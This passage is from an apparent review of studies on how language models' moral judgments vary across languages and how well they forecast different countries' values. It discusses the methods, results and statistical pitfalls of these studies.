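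### Asking in Chinese

*Made-in China, Thinking in America* does measure the gain. The study gave the MFQ-2 and the nineteen moral questions of the World Values Survey to ten American and ten Chinese models, in English and in Chinese. The human answers came from about 500 people in each country for the MFQ-2 and more than 2,300 in each for the survey. The study standardized each respondent's ratings to remove differences in how people and models use the scale, then measured how similar the patterns were, with 1 meaning identical and 0 unrelated.

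Asking in a country's language brought the answers closer to its people, but only by 0.042 on the survey and 0.017 on the MFQ-2. The models' lean toward Americans was far larger. Even when each group was compared with answers in its own language, the models were closer to Americans than to Chinese people by about 0.30 on the survey and 0.18 on the MFQ-2. So the shift is in the direction expected under the first possibility, at least for Chinese, but it is a small fraction of what it would take to match Chinese opinion.

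The difference on the MFQ-2 came mostly from care. Americans rated it above every other foundation, while Chinese participants gave it only average ratings. When answering in Chinese, all four of Aksoy's models rated care highest, as Americans do.

### Moral benchmarks in translation

In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) also tested less common languages. They machine-translated two English benchmarks, MoralExceptQA (148 stories about breaking a rule) and ETHICS (more than 130,000 scenarios in five parts), into Chinese, German, Hindi, Spanish and Urdu. Seven open models, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, read each scenario, reasoned step by step in the same language and gave a verdict.

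The table gives the models' average F1 scores on three parts of ETHICS. An F1 score measures agreement with the benchmark's labels on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Part of ETHICS | English | Spanish | German | Chinese | Hindi | Urdu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common-sense morality | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| Character traits (virtue) | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Well-being (utilitarianism) | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.79 |

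These scores don't show exactly how often verdicts change between languages. A model that agrees with 80% of the labels in both English and Urdu could give the same verdicts in both languages, or it could disagree with different labels in each and change up to 40% of its verdicts. But Mistral's score on character traits fell from 0.88 in English to 0.22 in Urdu, so many of its verdicts must have changed.

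Farid and colleagues sort the problems they found into five kinds:

- *Framework misfits*: the model reasons from a moral theory that doesn't fit the culture. Its explanations appealed more to duty and divine command in Hindi and Urdu, and more to consequences in English and Spanish.
- *Asymmetric judgments*: the same scenario gets opposite verdicts in two languages.
- *Uneven reasoning*: the explanations differ in structure even when the verdicts agree. Those in Hindi and Urdu dwell on who is affected and on the context, and those in English and Spanish on the decision.
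- *Loss in low-resource languages*: explanations in languages with little training text contain weaker signs of moral values.
- *Tilted values*: the model puts too much weight on some values, such as care, whatever the culture.

We can call all of these errors only if we know the right answer in each language. The labels came with the English benchmarks, and Farid and colleagues had no human verdicts in the other five languages. A model that judged as Urdu speakers do would also score lower wherever Urdu speakers disagree with the labels. The duty-based reasoning in Hindi and Urdu could even reflect cultural knowledge, but another language model classified the reasoning, and its biases about South Asian ethics may have affected the result.

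Still, most of the decline looks like poor performance. It was larger in languages with less training text, and models also failed more often to answer in the requested format in those languages. OLMo 2, the largest of the seven models, gave a usable answer to only 14% of the MoralExceptQA stories in Chinese, so its Chinese score is based on about 21 stories. Farid and colleagues also found some clear mismatches when they compared the models' values with those of populations. For instance, language about purity did more to make an act seem permissible in English than in Hindi or Urdu. They attribute such results to the training data rather than to the values of real communities.

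The steady scores on well-being suggest that the models could read Hindi and Urdu well enough for some tasks. The part on character traits may be harder to translate, because the models must judge whether a single word, such as "brave", fits a person in a story. A translation program given one word without context can easily choose the wrong sense.

### The language of the question and the language of the reasoning

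When a model answers a Chinese question, it usually also reasons in Chinese, and its verdict could change because of the language of the question or the language of the reasoning. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (Li, Kang and De Bie, 2026) separates their effects. It uses 847 personal conflicts from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", where people ask whether they behaved badly, and 1,048 dilemmas adapted to the same format from a Chinese benchmark. In one example, wealthy parents refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend unless she takes a paternity test. A model condemned the parents in English and sided with them in Chinese.

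Language models translated each dilemma into the other language. Nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek R1 and Grok 4, then judged every dilemma in all four combinations of question language and reasoning language. Li and colleagues set the reasoning language with instructions such as "You are a native Chinese speaker who thinks exclusively in Chinese".

For each combination, they calculated Y, the percentage of dilemmas in which the model judged that the writer was in the wrong. With E for English and C for Chinese, and the question's language written first, the two effects are

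reasoning effect = ½ × (|Y(E,C) − Y(E,E)| + |Y(C,C) − Y(C,E)|)

question effect = ½ × (|Y(C,E) − Y(E,E)| + |Y(C,C) − Y(E,C)|).

Suppose a model blames the writer in 42% of cases when the question and the reasoning are both in English, 35% when only the reasoning is in Chinese, 39% when only the question is in Chinese, and 31% when both are. Switching the reasoning to Chinese lowers the rate by 7 percentage points when the question is in English and by 8 when it is in Chinese, so the reasoning effect averages 7.5 points. Switching the question to Chinese lowers the rate by 3 points when the reasoning is in English and by 4 when it is in Chinese, so the question effect averages 3.5 points.

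On the Reddit dilemmas, changing the reasoning language shifted the rate of blame by 7.2 points on average, and changing the question language shifted it by 3.5. On the Chinese dilemmas, the figures were 6.9 and 3.3. By this measure, about two thirds of the shift comes from the language of the reasoning and one third from the language of the question. The effects varied widely between models. For Ernie, a Chinese model, changing the reasoning language shifted the rate by more than 20 points, while for Claude, both effects were below 3 points.

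The division looks different if we count the individual verdicts that change. For seven of the nine models, changing the question's language reversed more verdicts on the Chinese dilemmas than changing the reasoning language did. On the Reddit dilemmas, the two were roughly even. A change of language can reverse more verdicts yet move the overall rate less, because opposite reversals cancel out. If a new question language turns ten verdicts from guilty to innocent and eight the other way, 18 verdicts change but the net change is only two. If a new reasoning language turns twelve to innocent and three to guilty, 15 verdicts change but the net change is nine. The reasoning language therefore seems to push verdicts mostly in one direction, while the question language changes them more evenly in both directions.

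Most models judged more leniently in Chinese. Li and colleagues also estimated how much each moral foundation counted in a model's verdicts, and the ranking of the foundations stayed much the same across the four combinations (an average rank correlation of 0.88). The models apparently kept the same priorities but applied them less strictly. Similarly, in Aksoy's results, scores varied with the language but care nearly always ranked first.

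We can't tell whether the leniency brings models closer to Chinese people. No Chinese sample judged the Reddit dilemmas, and the only human verdicts on the Chinese dilemmas are the benchmark's own answers, half of which count as guilty in the adapted version. All thirteen models that Li and colleagues tested on the Chinese dilemmas blamed the writer less than half the time, even in English, so greater leniency took them further from the only human standard.

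The leniency may also have simpler causes. The models' reasoning in Chinese was about a quarter as long as in English, and shorter reasoning went with milder verdicts. Telling a model that it is a native Chinese speaker gives it a role, so its answer is partly a prediction of what such a speaker would say. When Li and colleagues told models to answer in Chinese but apply English moral standards, the effect shrank but did not disappear. Some models did not follow the instruction to reason in English about a Chinese question. Among those that did, the language of the reasoning still had 1.6 times as large an effect as the language of the question on the Chinese dilemmas.

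### Corruption, the rule of law and the language of the answer

Researchers without human verdicts can still check whether differences in a model's verdicts between languages match some known difference between countries. Powdthavee (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?*, tried this with the quality of public institutions. Where officials steal tax money, people may see tax evasion as a reasonable response and write about it that way. A model trained on their writing may then be more tolerant of evasion in their language.

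Six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3, rated the acceptability of acts from 1 to 5 in nine languages, from Danish to Bengali. Some stories involved bribes, whistleblowing, nepotism or taxes. Others concerned private matters, such as deceiving a friend, where institutions shouldn't matter.

In the first of two studies, the stories stated the institutional problem openly. Ratings of these stories varied slightly less across languages than ratings of the private ones (standard deviations of 0.188 and 0.200), although the hypothesis predicted that they would vary more. Language explained less than 0.2% of all the variation in ratings.

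Powdthavee suspected that words such as "informal payment to a government official" trigger a standard response that models learned in post-training. The second study therefore added versions that left the state of the institutions unclear. Ratings of these vaguer stories varied between languages more than ratings of the private ones, but the difference could be due to the stories' content. Comparing vague and open versions of the same story is better because it avoids this problem. The vague versions varied more between languages, but the increase was too small to rule out chance (p = 0.086).

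For each of the 36 pairs of languages, Powdthavee compared the difference in ratings with how far apart the countries were on three indices, covering corruption, the rule of law and press freedom. For the vague stories, the correlation was 0.158, which is too weak to distinguish from chance. Without Chinese it rose to 0.517, and chance alone would produce a correlation that high only about 3% of the time. Powdthavee had reasons for removing Chinese, including the evidence that models answer like Americans even in Chinese, but did so after seeing that Chinese fitted the pattern badly. Removing the worst-fitting of nine languages will usually raise a correlation, so a new study would need to test whether the stronger result holds.

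Even a strong correlation wouldn't show that models share the speakers' morality, because the indices measure governments, not moral opinions. People who have to pay bribes for permits may condemn bribery more than people who never encounter it. Powdthavee also gave each language one set of scores, although English and Swahili each have speakers in many countries.

### The model matters more than the language

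The newest comparison, *Same Judgment, Different Yes* (2026), covers eight recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6.1 sol. Huang, Lu and Cai collected 1.1 million replies about up to 105 short stories in English, Chinese, German, Japanese, Korean and French. They gave each model a score for every story in every language and correlated the resulting sets of scores.

| Profiles compared | All stories | Contested stories | Clear violations |
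|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, different languages | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Different models, same language | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.46 |

A model's answers in Japanese are thus usually more like its own answers in German than like another model's answers in Japanese. If models took their morality from each language's texts, we would expect the opposite. The result fits the post-training view well, since a company's training could give its model the same leanings in every language. The difference disappears on clear violations, because every model condemns them in every language. The correlations in that column are low because the answers vary so little.

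This is good evidence that the models don't have a separate morality for each language. But all six languages have plenty of training text, so the result may not hold for languages with less, such as Urdu or Swahili. There were also no human answers for each language, so it is unclear whether the small remaining shifts go toward the speakers' views.

A simpler test that counts every "yes" as agreement can record a change of verdict when only the way of answering has changed. For example, a Japanese speaker who disagrees may answer the question "Do you not agree?" with *hai* ("yes"), meaning "that's right, I don't". In the same study, the models' first word and the rest of their sentence gave opposite verdicts in 31% of replies to questions such as "Wasn't what Finn did wrong?", compared with 3% of replies to plain questions.

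### Translation, shared languages and bilingual people

Translation can create or hide differences between languages. Aksoy used official translations of the questionnaire, the safest choice, but most researchers have to translate their own material. In Powdthavee's studies, GPT-4o produced the versions in all nine languages and was also one of the six models tested. Li and colleagues repeated their experiment with Google Translate and got nearly the same ratio between the two effects, so their main result doesn't depend on one translator. Style is harder to control, because a translation may keep the facts of a Reddit post but lose the tone that makes its writer seem selfish.

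Models' weak performance in less common languages is a more serious problem for Farid and colleagues' results than for those on Chinese. The problem should shrink as models improve, and *Made-in China, Thinking in America* cites several studies in which larger and newer models answered moral dilemmas more consistently across languages. If better language skills explain that consistency, some of the variation in older studies was error that looked like cultural diversity. More consistent models would not necessarily be fairer, since a model could become equally Western in every language.

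A language is also rarely spoken in only one country, as the identical model scores for Mexico and Uruguay in Vicario and colleagues' study illustrate. *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* (2024) reduces this problem by choosing languages spoken mainly in one surveyed country, such as Indonesian, Amharic and Shona. But most of these languages have less training text than Spanish.

Finally, people's own judgments can change with the language, even when their culture stays the same. Costa, Foucart and colleagues (2014), in *Your Morals Depend on Language*, found that people were more willing to sacrifice one person to save five when they read the dilemma in a foreign language. They suggested that a foreign language provokes less emotion. Geipel, Hadjichristidis and Surian (2015), in *The Foreign Language Effect on Moral Judgment*, found the effect when the sacrifice meant pushing someone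 off a footbridge but not when it meant diverting a trolley. Emotions were weaker in both cases, so they attributed the effect to social and moral norms being harder to recall in a foreign language, rather than to weaker emotion.

In people, the language of the question has a very small effect on the verdict, and only in dilemmas that involve direct contact with the victim, according to a meta-analysis described in *Beyond Trolleyology*. *Ethical Reasoning and Moral Value Alignment of LLMs Depend on the Language* (2024) notes that the effect also tends to weaken as people become more fluent.

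Li and colleagues see a parallel between the human effect and the leniency of models that reason in Chinese. The emotional explanation is hard to apply to a language model, but Geipel and colleagues' explanation has a plausible counterpart: a model trained on little Urdu may have learned fewer of the norms that Urdu speakers express. The parallel is less convincing for Chinese, because Ernie's verdicts depended more on the reasoning language than any other model's, and Chinese is hardly a foreign language to Ernie. Even so, an Egyptian can answer differently in English and in Arabic without changing cultures, so a similar difference in a model's answers is not, by itself, evidence that it has learned two moralities.

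## Whether models know what other cultures think

A bilingual Egyptian can probably say what most Egyptians and most Americans think of divorce without sharing either view. Researchers test models for the same ability by asking them to predict how people in a named country would judge a moral issue. The results can help explain why a model might favor Western views by default. It may know no others, but that can't be the reason if it describes Nigerian opinion accurately.

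### From word probabilities to moral ratings

Many of these tests follow Aida Ramezani and Yang Xu's *Knowledge of cultural moral norms in large language models* (2023), which tested English-language models, including GPT-2 and GPT-3, against the World Values Survey and a Pew Research Center survey of about 40 countries. *EvalMORAAL* (Mohammadi, Giachanou and Bagheri, 2025) reports that GPT-3's scores in this study correlated with the World Values Survey at 0.35 to 0.41 and with Pew's survey at 0.50 to 0.66, depending on the prompt, and that they fitted Western countries better than others. Ramezani and Xu also found that training models on the survey answers improved their predictions for individual countries but made them worse at estimating moral norms in English when no country was named.

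The method turns a model's word predictions into a rating. Researchers take a sentence such as "In Nigeria, divorce is …" and compare the probabilities of two opposite endings:

Δ = log p(approving ending) − log p(condemning ending).

They average Δ over five pairs of endings, such as "right" and "wrong", and rescale the result to run from −1 to +1:

score = 2 × (Δ − lowest Δ) / (highest Δ − lowest Δ) − 1,

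where the lowest and highest values come from all the countries and acts for that model.

Suppose a model gives the approving ending a probability of 0.002 and the condemning one 0.008. Then Δ = ln(0.002/0.008) = −1.39. If the model's values of Δ run from −4 to 2, the score is 2 × 2.61/6 − 1 = −0.13. The score is nearly neutral, even though the model gives condemnation four times the probability of approval. Rescaling can therefore distort how strict a forecast looks, but it doesn't change a correlation, which doesn't depend on the level or the units.

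Small models did badly on this test. In *Large Language Models as Mirrors of Societal Moral Standards* (2024), most correlations with the survey data were negative. *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* tested whether five small models, including GPT-2 and BLOOM, could tell which acts countries disagree about. For each of the nineteen acts in the World Values Survey, the researchers calculated how much ratings varied between countries in the survey and in each model's scores. The two sets of variances had a correlation between −0.20 and −0.04 for every model, no better than chance.

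The models' scores also varied much less than the survey's, with variances of 0.004 to 0.021 compared with 0.075. This may not mean that the models understated the variation, because their scores are differences in log probabilities and may not be in units comparable to survey ratings. The near-zero correlations don't depend on the units, so they are better evidence that these models knew little about where countries disagree.

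### Two sets of numbers for the same models

Larger models do much better, although it is hard to say by how much. The same group at Utrecht University has published two sets of correlations with the World Values Survey. The earlier study, which compared GPT-2 with GPT-4o, used word probabilities for open models and asked OpenAI's models for a number. For *EvalMORAAL*, Mohammadi and colleagues gave a longer task to 20 models released between 2020 and 2025. Each model had to recall a country's main norms about an act, reason step by step about whether people there accept it, and give a number from −1 to +1. They averaged five such answers and also calculated word-probability scores.

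| Model | Earlier study | *EvalMORAAL*, word probabilities | *EvalMORAAL*, rating after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.504 (rating) | 0.795 | 0.890 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.472 (rating) | 0.719 | 0.837 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.543 (rating) | 0.595 | 0.704 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.036 (word probabilities) | 0.661 | 0.750 |

Claude 3 Opus had the highest correlation in *EvalMORAAL*, at 0.903, and o1-mini, a small OpenAI model trained to reason at length, had the lowest, at 0.666.

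Reasoning before answering may explain GPT-4o's improvement from 0.504 to 0.890, since ratings given after reasoning did better than word probabilities for all 20 models. It can't explain why Llama 3.3 70B's correlation rose from 0.036 to 0.661, because both figures came from word probabilities. The sentences were similar and three of the five pairs of endings were the same, so either small details of the procedure have a very large effect or one of the two figures is wrong. It is also unclear how Mohammadi and colleagues obtained word probabilities for closed models, since OpenAI's interface had not supplied them for the earlier study.

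Other work gives reason to expect such sensitivity. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) tested Llama 3, Mistral 2, EuroLLM and Qwen 2.5 with and without step-by-step reasoning, and with words chosen either by always taking the most probable one or by drawing at random from the likely ones. The conclusions depended on these choices and on the measure of similarity. The researchers also point out that most measures treat each question separately. People who accept divorce, for example, may also tend to accept abortion, and a model could match the average answer to each question while missing the connection between them.

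### How a correlation can hide ignorance

Even a reliable correlation of 0.9 would not mean that a model knows how countries differ. Mohammadi and colleagues calculated theirs over 1,045 country-act pairs (55 countries × 19 acts). Such a *pooled correlation* mixes knowledge of which acts people condemn more than others with knowledge of which countries are stricter about a given act.

The invented table below separates them. The model has confused country A with country C, so it gives each country's ratings to the other.

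| Act | A: people | A: model | B: people | B: model | C: people | C: model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking a bribe | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Abortion | 3 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Divorce | 7 | 9 | 8 | 8 | 9 | 7 |

Over all nine pairs, the correlation between people and model is 0.87, close to GPT-4o's score. But for each act taken separately, the correlation across the three countries is −1, so the model is wrong about every difference between countries. The pooled figure is high because the model correctly predicts that people everywhere object more to bribery than to divorce, and the acts differ more from each other than the countries do.

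Calculating a separate correlation for each country doesn't help. The model's three ratings for country A have a correlation of 0.99 with the ratings people there gave, even though the model's ratings are actually those of country C. Only a *within-topic correlation*, which compares countries on a single act, tests whether a model can tell the countries apart.

Mohammadi and colleagues mainly report pooled correlations, but their average errors for each act allow a rough check of whether models capture differences between countries. On sex before marriage, country averages have a standard deviation of about 0.47 on a scale from −1 to +1. If these averages roughly follow a bell curve, guessing the world average for every country would give an average error of about 0.8 × 0.47 = 0.38. The average error was 0.26 for the three best models (Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o and Gemini Pro), 0.32 for the middle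 group and 0.40 for the weakest group. So the best models captured some of the differences between countries on this question, while the weakest group did no better than guessing the world average every time.

The three best models did less well over all nineteen acts. Their errors averaged 0.28. Always giving each act's true world average would produce an error of about 0.22, based on the variance of 0.075 between countries. The models often misjudged how strict people are in general. On bribery, where countries hardly differ, even these three were off by 0.22, about one point on the survey's ten-point scale.

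The largest errors came on political violence, terrorism and wife-beating. The 20 models' forecasts for terrorism averaged −0.91, nearly the bottom of the scale, but the errors ranged from 0.37 for the best group to 0.59 for the weakest. Since people's answers could hardly be lower than those forecasts, the models must have mostly underestimated how acceptable people find terrorism. GPT-4o erred in the same direction when it gave wife-beating the lowest rating for every Kenyan respondent. But the survey coding exaggerates the error. Mohammadi and colleagues counted "don't know" and refusals as 0, the middle of the scale, which makes people look more tolerant of terrorism than they are.

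### The gap between Western countries and others

The average correlation across models in *EvalMORAAL* was 0.82 for Western regions and 0.61 for other regions. It was lowest in Sub-Saharan Africa, South Asia and the Middle East. Mohammadi and colleagues interpret the gap as a sign of poorer knowledge of these regions, which is plausible given how little of the training text comes from there.

Part of the gap could be statistical, however. In countries where people condemn nearly all nineteen acts, the ratings bunch at the bottom of the scale, and an error of a given size disturbs their order more. If a model's ratings equal the true ones plus random errors, the correlation is

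r = s / √(s² + e²),

where s is the spread of the true ratings across acts and e is the spread of the errors. With an error of 0.30 everywhere, a country whose ratings have a spread of 0.45 gets a correlation of 0.83, and one with a spread of 0.25 gets 0.64. These numbers are invented, but they produce almost the same gap for a model that knows both countries equally well. Comparing average errors by region, instead of correlations, would settle how much of the gap is real.

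*Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models* (Aliah Zewail, Alexandra Figueroa, Jesse Graham and Mohammad Atari, *PNAS*, March 2026) makes that kind of comparison. The researchers had answers from 90,802 people in 48 countries to a questionnaire covering the same six moral concerns as Aksoy's, from care to purity. They asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o ten times per statement how the average person in each country would respond, and ran similar tests on Llama models and Gemini Pro.

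*Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the models overestimated the moral concern of people in Western countries such as the United States, Canada and Australia, and underestimated it in countries such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. Overall, the forecasts were furthest from real answers in the Middle East and Sub-Saharan Africa.

The researchers then tested whether the language of the questions or the choice of questionnaire could explain the result. They surveyed another 4,666 people in nine countries in local languages, including Arabic, Spanish and Urdu, and asked the models in the same languages. The models still underestimated moral concern outside the West. The researchers also used a questionnaire based on the theory of morality as cooperation, which Curry and colleagues tested on ethnographies. They found the same pattern in data covering 63 countries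 and 29 languages.

In the conference abstract *Do AI Systems Accurately Estimate Moral Diversity Around the Globe?*, Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues (2026) call this stereotyping of non-Western populations. The word fits if models rate Nigerians as caring less about morality than Canadians do. But compression, where a model's estimates for different countries are too close together, would produce the same errors. Suppose Canadians average 3.4 on some concern and Nigerians 4.2, and a model estimates 3.8 for both. It overestimates Canadians by 0.4 and underestimates Nigerians by 0.4, without ranking one above the other. To tell these explanations apart, we would need to know whether the models put the countries in the wrong order or only too close together.

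People in some countries agree more readily with questionnaire statements regardless of content, which could add to the errors. A model that accounted for their values but not this habit would estimate their scores too low. The participants were also volunteers recruited online, who may be more educated and globally connected than other people in their countries. The researchers weighted the answers by age and sex, which corrects only some of this bias.

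Some errors affected nearly all countries. The preprint's abstract reports that the models overestimated care in particular and underestimated purity. When Aksoy asked models for their own answers, care ranked first in almost every language. A model's forecasts may therefore be biased toward its own answers.

### Naming a country in four ways

Wedgwood and colleagues tested whether the way of naming a country affects the answer. They put the 101 survey questions from their comparison of default answers to the same four models, for thirteen combinations of country and language, such as Arabic for Egypt, Jordan and Morocco. Each model answered under four conditions:

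- *Language*: the question in the local language, with no country named.
- *User*: the same, with a statement such as "I am from Jordan."
- *Role-play*: an instruction to answer as if from Jordan.
- *Forecast*: a request to say how someone from Jordan would answer.

They then calculated the gain, meaning how much closer each answer was to the country's real answers than the model's default answer in English.

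| Model | Language | User | Role-play | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Asking in the local language made the answers worse for three of the four models. Asking for an explicit forecast worked better than asking for role-play for every model except Claude. Forecasting did better in all thirteen cases for GPT-5.4 and Gemini, in eleven for Qwen and in seven for Claude.

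So a model can contain more information about a country than its answers show when it plays someone from there. Wedgwood and colleagues suggest that the first two ways of naming a country still prompt the model to give its own response, while asking for a forecast makes the question factual. Post-training may widen this difference, since a model trained not to endorse certain views may be more likely to report them than to express them in the first person.

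Forecasting reduced the distance between GPT-5.4's answers and the real ones by 21%, from 0.343 to 0.270. The gains look relatively small partly because each model gave a single answer, so disagreement among people again inflates the distances. If the best possible single answer were 0.20 away, forecasting would have removed about half of GPT-5.4's avoidable error.

The prompts may also have made the forecasts less accurate. Every prompt, including those that requested a forecast, ended with an instruction to choose the option "that best matches your view" if unsure. A model that followed this instruction literally would give its own opinion whenever it was unsure what Jordanians think.

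Gemini's lead is also harder to interpret because it gave a usable answer to only 79% of the forecasting questions, compared with 97% for GPT-5.4. It refused most often in Arabic. If it mainly declined the questions that were hardest for it, answering every question would have lowered its average gain.

The gains were largest for countries such as Jordan, Egypt, India and China, and smallest for Britain, Canada and the United States. Qwen's forecasts for those last three countries were less accurate than its default answers, and for GPT-5.4, forecasting added only 0.010 for Britain and 0.025 for the United States. Naming a country can't improve a model's answers much if its default answers already resemble that country's. The pattern supports the view that models' defaults are Western, although Wedgwood and colleagues set out to measure the forecasts.

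The subject of the question also mattered. GPT-5.4's gain was 0.187 on religion and science and 0.076 on the 24 questions about morality and worldview. All four models moved in the right direction on how religious a country is, but they did poorly on trust in institutions. GPT-5.4, for instance, missed the unusually high trust that people in China report. Models may have learned the most familiar facts about a society, such as that Jordanians are religious, and infer the rest.

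Two models built for particular regions improved less than the four general models when asked to forecast how people there would answer. For Arabic-speaking countries, the forecasts of Jais, an Arabic model, were slightly further from the real answers than its English default was (a gain of −0.022), while GPT-5.4's forecasts improved on its default by 0.114. YandexGPT's gain for Russia was 0.010, compared with 0.081 for GPT-5.4. Both regional models were small, with 8 billion parameters each, so these results may reflect size more than origin.

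### Where countries are, and where they were

Researchers can avoid the problem with single answers by asking a model for the whole spread of opinion, such as the percentage of Iranians who would choose each number from 1 to 10. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* did this for 40 countries with four models: GPT-5.5, Qwen3.6-Plus, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. The researchers asked the ten questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map, repeated each request ten times, and measured how far the resulting position on the map was from the country's most recent survey position. For comparison, they also asked about "a population of adults" without naming a country.

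| Model | Error with no country named | Error with country named | Error removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.53 | 0.15 | 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.49 | 0.18 | 64% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.55 | 0.19 | 65% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 0.62 | 0.24 | 61% |

The average country is 0.40 from the center of the map, so a model that placed every country at the center would have an average error of 0.40. All four models had errors well below that when the prompt named a country. When it named no country, their errors were all above 0.40, so the population of adults they described was not an average of the world's countries.

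These forecasts look much better than those in Wedgwood and colleagues' study. The models are newer, and they give percentages, which can represent a divided public in a way a single answer can't. Combining ten questions into two coordinates also lets errors cancel, so a model could place Iran correctly while overestimating Iranians' tolerance of abortion and underestimating their support for teaching children independence. Also, few of the ten questions concern moral judgments.

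The regional pattern also differs from the one that Zewail and colleagues found. The models placed Iran most accurately, with an average error of 0.09, and Thailand least accurately, at 0.40. Taiwan, South Korea and Japan were also among the five worst. The map gives a lot of weight to religion, where models seem to be most accurate, so they may score better on strongly religious countries. Whether models do poorly on the Middle East therefore depends on the questions and perhaps on the age of the models.

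The models' forecasts compressed the differences between countries much less than the small models of earlier years did. On the axis from traditional to secular values, the spread of countries in Claude's forecasts was only 0.65 times the real spread. On the axis from survival to self-expression values, the ratio was 0.77 for Qwen, and Claude's forecasts were also slightly compressed. The other five combinations of model and axis showed no clear compression.

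Models are less reliable about how a country's views change over time. When the prompt named a country but no year, the forecast was often closer to an earlier survey than to the latest one. On average, forecasts lagged the latest survey by 4.5 years for Gemini, 4.7 for Qwen, 6.0 for GPT-5.5 and 7.0 for Claude.

However, the lag is partly due to how it was measured. The researchers matched each forecast to one of a country's three or four surveys. Since a forecast couldn't be matched to anything later than the latest survey, random error could only make it look old. Matching forecasts to surveys at random would give an average lag of about 1.2 surveys. The four models' lag was 0.7 to 1.0 surveys, which is not much smaller. Averaged over all countries, their forecasts were closest to the latest survey, so the evidence that they describe the past is weaker than it seems from the lag in years.

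A stronger test named both the country and the year of each survey since about 1999, and compared the change the model described with the real change. Models got the general direction right for 83% to 92% of countries. But most countries moved the same way, toward secular and self-expression values, so a model could do well by predicting that every society modernizes. In the ten countries that changed most steadily, such as Germany, Turkey and Brazil, the models captured only 45% to 68% of the change. In four countries that hardly changed, they overstated the change.

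The researchers also tested whether the models' estimates captured when a country changed. They shuffled each model's estimated changes between surveys, so that the estimate for 2005 to 2012 might be compared with the real change from 2012 to 2017. If the model had the timing right, shuffling should make the match worse. It did so clearly for Gemini and barely for Claude, but not for GPT-5.5 or Qwen. In the 14 countries with four surveys, where there are more changes to shuffle, it also made the match worse for GPT-5.5.

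Six countries, including India, Japan and Zimbabwe, reversed direction during the period. Four models each had to reproduce these six reversals, and in only four of the 24 cases the model turned sharply at the right survey and covered at least half the real distance. In one of the failures, Claude correctly had Zimbabwe turn back in 2012, but by only 19% of the real distance.

These failures matter most for contested items, on which opinion can change quickly. They also make it less likely that the good forecasts came from memorizing the survey's public results. A model that had memorized them should have reproduced the changes in countries' opinions, and naming the year should have improved its forecasts, but naming the year of the latest survey made almost no difference.

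### From forecasts back to default judgments

Comparing models' answers with and without a country named gives the best evidence on why their default answers resemble some cultures' more than others'. The same four models whose default answers were 0.49 to 0.62 from a typical country's could get within 0.24 when told which country was meant. They had learned a good deal about the values of Iranians and Nigerians, so ignorance can't be the only reason their default answers resemble those of other people. More text from Nigeria might improve models' predictions about Nigerians without changing their default answers.

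Accurate forecasts of what other cultures think are a problem for the simplest explanation behind the Western view, that a model applies Western morality because its training text covers little else. Western text may still determine which perspective a model adopts when the prompt doesn't suggest another. The post-training view can explain the forecasts just as easily, since a company can train a model to answer from one perspective without removing what it has learned about others. The forecasts are also compatible with a shared morality, just as an anthropologist may know exactly how societies disagree about divorce and have moderate views on it.

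Poor forecasts are harder to interpret, because a model may lack knowledge or may let its own judgment influence its estimate. We can write the second possibility as

F = H + λ × (D − H),

where H is the country's real average, D is the model's default and F is its forecast. If λ is 0, the default has no influence, and if it is 1, the model simply reports its own view. Suppose Nigerians rate homosexuality at 2, the model's default is 9 and its forecast is 3.4. The forecast has moved 1.4 points of the 7 between them, so λ is 0.2. Errors from ignorance alone should fall on both sides of the truth, or lie close to the world average, unless the model's information is itself slanted.

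Several of the errors point toward the default. Three of the four models in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* placed countries too far toward self-expression values, the side of the map where models' own answers also fall. The overestimates of care and the overly strict forecasts about terrorism also fit this pattern. But Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini also placed countries slightly too far toward traditional values, which is hard to attribute to a secular default and looks more like exaggerating how different other societies are. A model can make both kinds of error in the same forecast. For example, it might overstate both how religious Jordanians are and how much they value free speech.

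No study here estimated λ, although doing so would require only a default answer and a forecast for each act and country. Researchers would have to estimate it separately for each act, because D and H are so close on bribery that the default's influence would hardly show. On homosexuality or abortion, forecasts consistently skewed toward the model's own rating would provide evidence of that rating even if the model gives none when asked.

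## Whether these tests measure moral judgment

Every comparison between a model and a country assumes that the model has a moral position. Skeptics doubt this, arguing that a model composes each answer to fit the question and would have answered differently if the wording had been different. If they are right, a model's place on the cultural map depends mostly on how researchers asked, and there is no stable morality for any of the three views to explain.

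### From forced answers to three assumptions

The argument first became prominent in research on politics. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) examined the Political Compass Test, an online quiz of 62 propositions with four answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and no neutral option. In ten of the twelve earlier studies that gave language models this quiz, researchers had pressed the models to pick an option. Without that pressure, four of ten models from 2023 never picked one, and no model picked one for more than 76% of the propositions. In a sample of 100 replies where models didn't pick an option, they stressed in 95 that they could not express an opinion, and in 63 they gave arguments for both sides.

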